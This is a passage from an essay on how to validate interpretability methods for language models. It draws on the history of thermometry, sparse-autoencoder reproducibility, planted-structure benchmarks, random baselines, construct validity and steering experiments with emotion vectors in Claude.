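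But later words carry information about earlier ones. A reader who sees "Holmes" can guess that the previous word was "Sherlock", so the embedding of "Holmes" can help to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock" even if the listener expected nothing. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the brain recordings with the sound of the story. A sound recording can't anticipate anything, yet the embedding of each word predicted the sound before it. The predictions were again better for words that were easy to guess in natural speech, but not in a dataset with less natural speech.

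Schönmann and colleagues then tried to remove the overlap between neighboring words. They excluded repeated word pairs, as Goldstein and colleagues had done, and separately subtracted from each embedding the part that could be predicted from the previous word. The embeddings still predicted the earlier sound. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) concluded that methods of this kind can't establish a mechanism without experiments that test causes directly.

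Evidence for prediction also comes from outside these methods. People read unexpected words more slowly, and their brains respond differently to them. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) found that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, still modestly predicted activity in the language network after the researchers removed the effect of word rate. But difficulty fitting a word into the sentence could also explain these results. Schönmann and colleagues point out that psycholinguists first proposed surprisal as a measure of that difficulty, which a listener could have without predicting anything.

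## What kind of test can break the circle?

Researchers can sometimes check a disputed method against independent evidence. Reading times, for example, help to check claims about prediction in the brain. The makers of early thermometers had no such evidence, because nothing else measured temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how physicists still learned which thermometers to trust.

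### Thermometers that disagreed with themselves

A thermometer maker marks the level of the thermometer's liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, labels the marks 0 and 100, and divides the space between them evenly. Thermometers made this way agree at 0 and 100 but differ in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26, according to a table in NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature*. To find out which is right, we would need to know how each liquid expands with temperature, and measuring that takes a thermometer that already works.

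In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should end up halfway between the two, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6, while the alcohol one read 33.7 and the water one 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption, so the test could not persuade him.

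In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault took on an easier problem, which was whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. He built several of each type, varied a detail that should not matter, and compared their readings under the same conditions. He varied the glass in the mercury thermometers. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in crystal read 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass read 354. He varied the density of the air in the air thermometers, and their readings differed by at most 0.29 degrees. He rejected mercury for high temperatures and kept air.

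This test, which Regnault called comparability, needs almost no theory. It assumes only that a bath has one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong. But two water thermometers could agree with each other and both read 26 in a bath where a mercury thermometer read 50. As Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but he did not show that they were correct.

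Physicists also improved their instruments by successive correction, which Chang calls epistemic iteration. NYU's notes include his example of a problem that Daniel Fahrenheit met when he mixed hot and cold liquids. The vessel absorbs or releases heat, so it ought to start at the temperature of the mixture, which is the very thing the experiment is meant to find. Suppose the true answer is 50 degrees, the vessel starts at 20, and warming it takes a quarter as much heat per degree as warming the liquid. The first result is

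(50 + 0.25 × 20) / 1.25 = 44.

The experimenter then warms the vessel to 44 degrees, repeats the experiment with fresh liquid, and gets 48.8. The next two rounds give 49.8 and 49.95.

The procedure resembles the way the laboratory and the psychologist took turns raising their confidence in the method and the theory. But they had only one observation between them, while this experimenter makes a new one in every round, and the readings might never settle. Even if the readings do settle, they can be wrong. For example, if the apparatus always loses heat to the room, they will settle on a temperature that is too low.

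Philosophers disagree about what convergence proves. Chang thinks scientific progress can't mean getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a reading with the temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that scientists often reach the same value from quite different assumptions. Jean Perrin calculated the number of particles in a mole from the jiggling of tiny grains in liquid, and Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge led to nearly the same number. Isaac's argument is convincing when the assumptions differ that much, but a shared bias could explain the agreement when they are more alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns.

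### Do the methods agree with themselves?

Regnault's test has a close analogue for sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a model's activations into separate features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, with Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their features.

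Regnault would have rejected a thermometer like that. But he could assume that a bath has one temperature, whereas a layer of activations may not have one correct list of features, just as a country can be divided sensibly into regions in more than one way. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful breakdown of the activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

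Emotion vectors do better in some comparisons. Hollowell's usually matched across two halves of his story topics, yet two versions of Jeong's extraction procedure gave almost unrelated results for the same model. It is hard to say how much this counts against the vectors, because some of the settings that differed, unlike Regnault's glass, may be expected to change the result. For example, a model may really represent emotion differently in different layers. Researchers would have to say beforehand which choices should make no difference. Obvious candidates are the random seed and who writes the stories.

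Successive correction should work too. Hollowell found that his fear vectors responded most strongly to passages about racing hearts. A laboratory could use those vectors to find such passages, collect frightening stories that don't mention the heart, extract new vectors from them, and look for the next fault. Each round would use new text, just as each round of Fahrenheit's problem uses fresh liquid.

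### Models with a known answer

Researchers can build a model whose structure they already know, then check whether a method finds that structure. Tracr, for example, turns a written algorithm into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. *InterpBench* (2024) argues that such models are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. It provides transformers that also implement a known algorithm but have weights and activations more like those of ordinary trained models.

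Tests of this kind can measure the artifact rate directly. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) tests whether parts of a model exchange information through a shared internal interface or in some other way. Its method, run without access to the answers, correctly classified 14 of 16 planted structures. It wrongly reported a purely shared interface in one of the 12 models that lacked one (8 percent). With so few models, the true rate could be as high as 38 percent.

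In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in artificial 100-dimensional activations, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the planted features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Researchers who didn't know which features had been planted would probably have taken the 71 percent as a sign of success.

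Failing to find planted structure counts against a method, but a method that finds it may still fail on a real model. *Hidden APIs* warns that synthetic structure is easier to find. Researchers also plant behaviors by giving an ordinary language model extra training, and call the result a model organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on these models depend strongly on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking that the altered model keeps its general abilities and that its activations still look natural, two things earlier projects had mostly not measured.

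For emotion, a laboratory could train small models on invented stories about creatures whose moods either lie on a circle or fall into six unrelated groups. It could then count how often the usual analysis finds a circle when the moods actually fall into six groups. This artifact rate for the circumplex would apply only to models like those.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An easier check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders, training them on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of those models. Another language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings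 the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

Even in a random network, an autoencoder can correctly find a feature that responds to one word, because the network still gives that word the same starting numbers each time. Heap and colleagues could tell trained and random networks apart by counting how many different tokens each feature responded to. This variety grew in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones. The usual score measures whether a feature is easy to describe, not whether the model learned it.

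Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on real activations. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing specific facts in the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The loosest version was not entirely random, because each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned feature that was at right angles to it. Even so, scores this close can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

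The embedding baseline for emotion vectors used embeddings that the model had already learned, so a randomized model would complement it. A randomized model would probably still produce some structure, because stories that share many words have similar averages even when each word's numbers are random. Subtracting that structure would isolate what the trained model had learned, but that could concern emotion or almost any other kind of meaning.

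### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have faced this problem for decades, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a concept such as anxiety belongs to a network of laws that link it to other concepts and to behavior. To establish a test's construct validity, meaning that it measures the intended concept, researchers check predictions from this network. As in Duhem's problem, when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory, or the design of the experiment.

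Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes construct validation as testing a measure and its theory at the same time. This would be circular if one correlation had to support both, but Cronbach and Meehl wanted many different predictions, each of which could fail. Psychologists have not always met that standard. In *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology*, Kellen partly blames the field's slow progress on its failure to acknowledge the problem that Regnault faced.

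In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more specific check. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, which they called convergent validation. Measures of different traits should not agree too closely, which they called discriminant validation. Suppose a laboratory uses emotion vectors to score 200 passages for fear and anger, asks people to rate the same passages, and finds these correlations:

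| | Fear vector | Anger vector | Fear rating | Anger rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear vector | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Anger vector | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Fear rating | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Anger rating | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

Each vector correlates at 0.6 with ratings of its own emotion. But the two vectors correlate with each other at 0.8, while people's ratings of fear and anger correlate at only 0.3, so both vectors could be detecting mainly unpleasantness. If the laboratory subtracts one vector's score from the other's, and does the same with the ratings, the two differences correlate at only 0.27, a weakness that a check against valence would miss.

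The same reasoning applies to whole lists of words. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that emotions are special in Claude, and they say similar methods could extract vectors for hunger or soreness. Researchers could make a second list of words for bodily states and character traits, such as "hungry", "dizzy" and "punctual", and use stories written to the same design. If pleasantness again dominated the first component, the valence axis in Claude would be one case of a general pattern in meaning.

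The emotion words and the control words must cover a similar range of pleasantness. If the control words varied only half as much, a correlation of 0.81 would fall to about 0.57 for that reason alone, and pleasantness would wrongly seem to matter more for emotions. A well-matched control list can show whether a pattern is specific to emotion words, but not whether it reflects feelings, since people write about the things named in both lists.

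### A prediction on which the theories disagree

Since every rival theory expects a valence axis, a better test would find a case in which two theories predict opposite results. Take three situations, with invented ratings on scales from −1 to 1:

| Situation | Emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running from a dog | Fear | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Confronting a dishonest landlord | Anger | −0.6 | 0.6 |
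| Waiting for a biopsy result | Fear | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The dog is 0.2 from the landlord and 0.7 from the biopsy on the map of valence and arousal. A strictly dimensional account therefore predicts that a model's activations for the dog will be closer to those for the landlord than to those for the biopsy. A basic-emotion account predicts the opposite, because the dog and the biopsy both involve fear.

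One such trio proves little, since dogs, landlords and hospitals differ in many other ways. The researchers would need perhaps 100 trios, written by people who avoid naming the emotion. One group of people would rate valence and arousal, and a separate group would choose the emotion. The researchers should drop any trio in which simple word counts favor one answer. If neither account were right and each trio were a coin toss, the dimensional prediction would succeed in 40 to 60 of the 100 trios about 95 percent of the time. If it succeeded in 80 trios, or in only 20, the result would clearly favor one account.

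Even if the test favored basic emotion theory over the dimensional account, it would not establish the theory, because appraisal theorists, who link anger to blame, also expect fear and anger to separate. Distinguishing basic emotion theory from appraisal theory would take further trios, such as one that includes anger at a computer when nobody is to blame. The result would bear on a theory of human emotion only if the theory's supporters agreed that the structure of feelings carries over into writing.

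### Agreeing on the test with an opponent

Preregistration would set the analysis of those trios in advance, but a theorist whose prediction failed could still say that the test was irrelevant. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory.

A large example is the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in April 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a network is connected and is located mainly toward the back of the brain. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths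 of time.

The first theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which the researchers mostly did not find. The second predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible, which they did not find either. Other predictions of both theories succeeded. The theories' leading supporters did not give them up. An agreed test can't force them to, because they can still blame an assumption connecting the theory to the experiment, but they can't easily deny afterward that they made the failed prediction.

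Azari and colleagues' mixed team did not hold a contest of this kind, and one over language models might never start, because a basic-emotion theorist could reasonably refuse to test the theory on a system with no body. She would then have to stop citing models as evidence when they match her theory, which would itself be a useful result.

### Changing the model directly

Defenders of emotion vectors can answer the charge of circularity without rival theories, word lists or outside ratings. If adding the "hostile" vector makes a model's behavior more hostile, the vector has the effect its label describes, and researchers can find this out without assuming the circumplex. This is the strongest answer to the charge, and it is largely right as a defense of the method.

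Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which included being trusted with something important and helping to defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. An activity tended to score higher the more strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more strongly it activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

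They then added vectors to the activations while the model read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77 percent with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the size of a vector's effect correlated at 0.85 with the correlation measured for it earlier.

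That is strong evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices, but weaker evidence that each vector represents its own emotion, because a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant could produce the whole pattern. The researchers also picked the 35 vectors to include both positive and negative correlations, and a wide spread tends to raise a figure like 0.85. A more specific test would compare "hostile" with "afraid", which are both unpleasant, to see whether "hostile" leads a character to attack and "afraid" leads the character to run.

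The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the reading. Steering changes the vector and observes the behavior. In the same study, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the opposite causal direction by changing the situation and observing the vector. For example, they raised a dose of Tylenol in a user's message from safe to dangerous and left the other words alone. The emotion readings changed with the dose, so they respond to what a message means and not only to its vocabulary.

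Removing a direction from a model's activations shows whether the model relies on it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models and tested whether the models needed them to judge a text as positive or negative. Because removing anything from the activations may do some damage, the paper compared each removal with the removal of random directions, scaled so that both changed the activations by the same amount.

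| Model | Extra accuracy lost on tweets | Extra accuracy lost on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.39 points | 0.66 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.10 points | 0.57 points |

Each test used 600 texts, so the largest of these figures is about 14 tweets. After correction for the number of tests, the effects were statistically significant for tweets but not for film reviews. The effects may be so small partly because of the matching. The researchers removed seven directions at a time, and in the smaller model seven random directions contain on average less than 1 percent of an activation's squared length, so the researchers could remove only a little of the emotion directions too.

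Random directions are also an easy control to beat, because they probably carry little meaning. Joy is positive and disgust is negative, so removing their directions could harm the model's judgment of sentiment even if nothing specific to emotion is involved. Khan and colleagues say their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". A harder comparison would use directions from pleasant and unpleasant words that don't name emotions.

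Better controls would strengthen the case for the method, but not for any theory of human emotion. Adding a "choleric" vector to the model trained on medieval medicine would presumably make it write about hot-tempered men with too much yellow bile, and removing the vector would make it worse at answering questions about them. Both interventions would work even though yellow bile has nothing to do with temper. Similarly, basic-emotion theorists and constructionists would both expect an "afraid" vector to make characters tremble and run, because frightened people in books do.

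Lin's workflow similarly requires evidence from interventions when researchers present a language model as an account of how human minds work, but not when they use it as a tool or describe its behavior. Researchers who present a model this way must also show that their measure works the same way in people and models before comparing the scores directly. Steering could still suggest something new about people, such as an unexpected effect of desperation on honesty, but psychologists would have to study desperate people to find out whether it was true.
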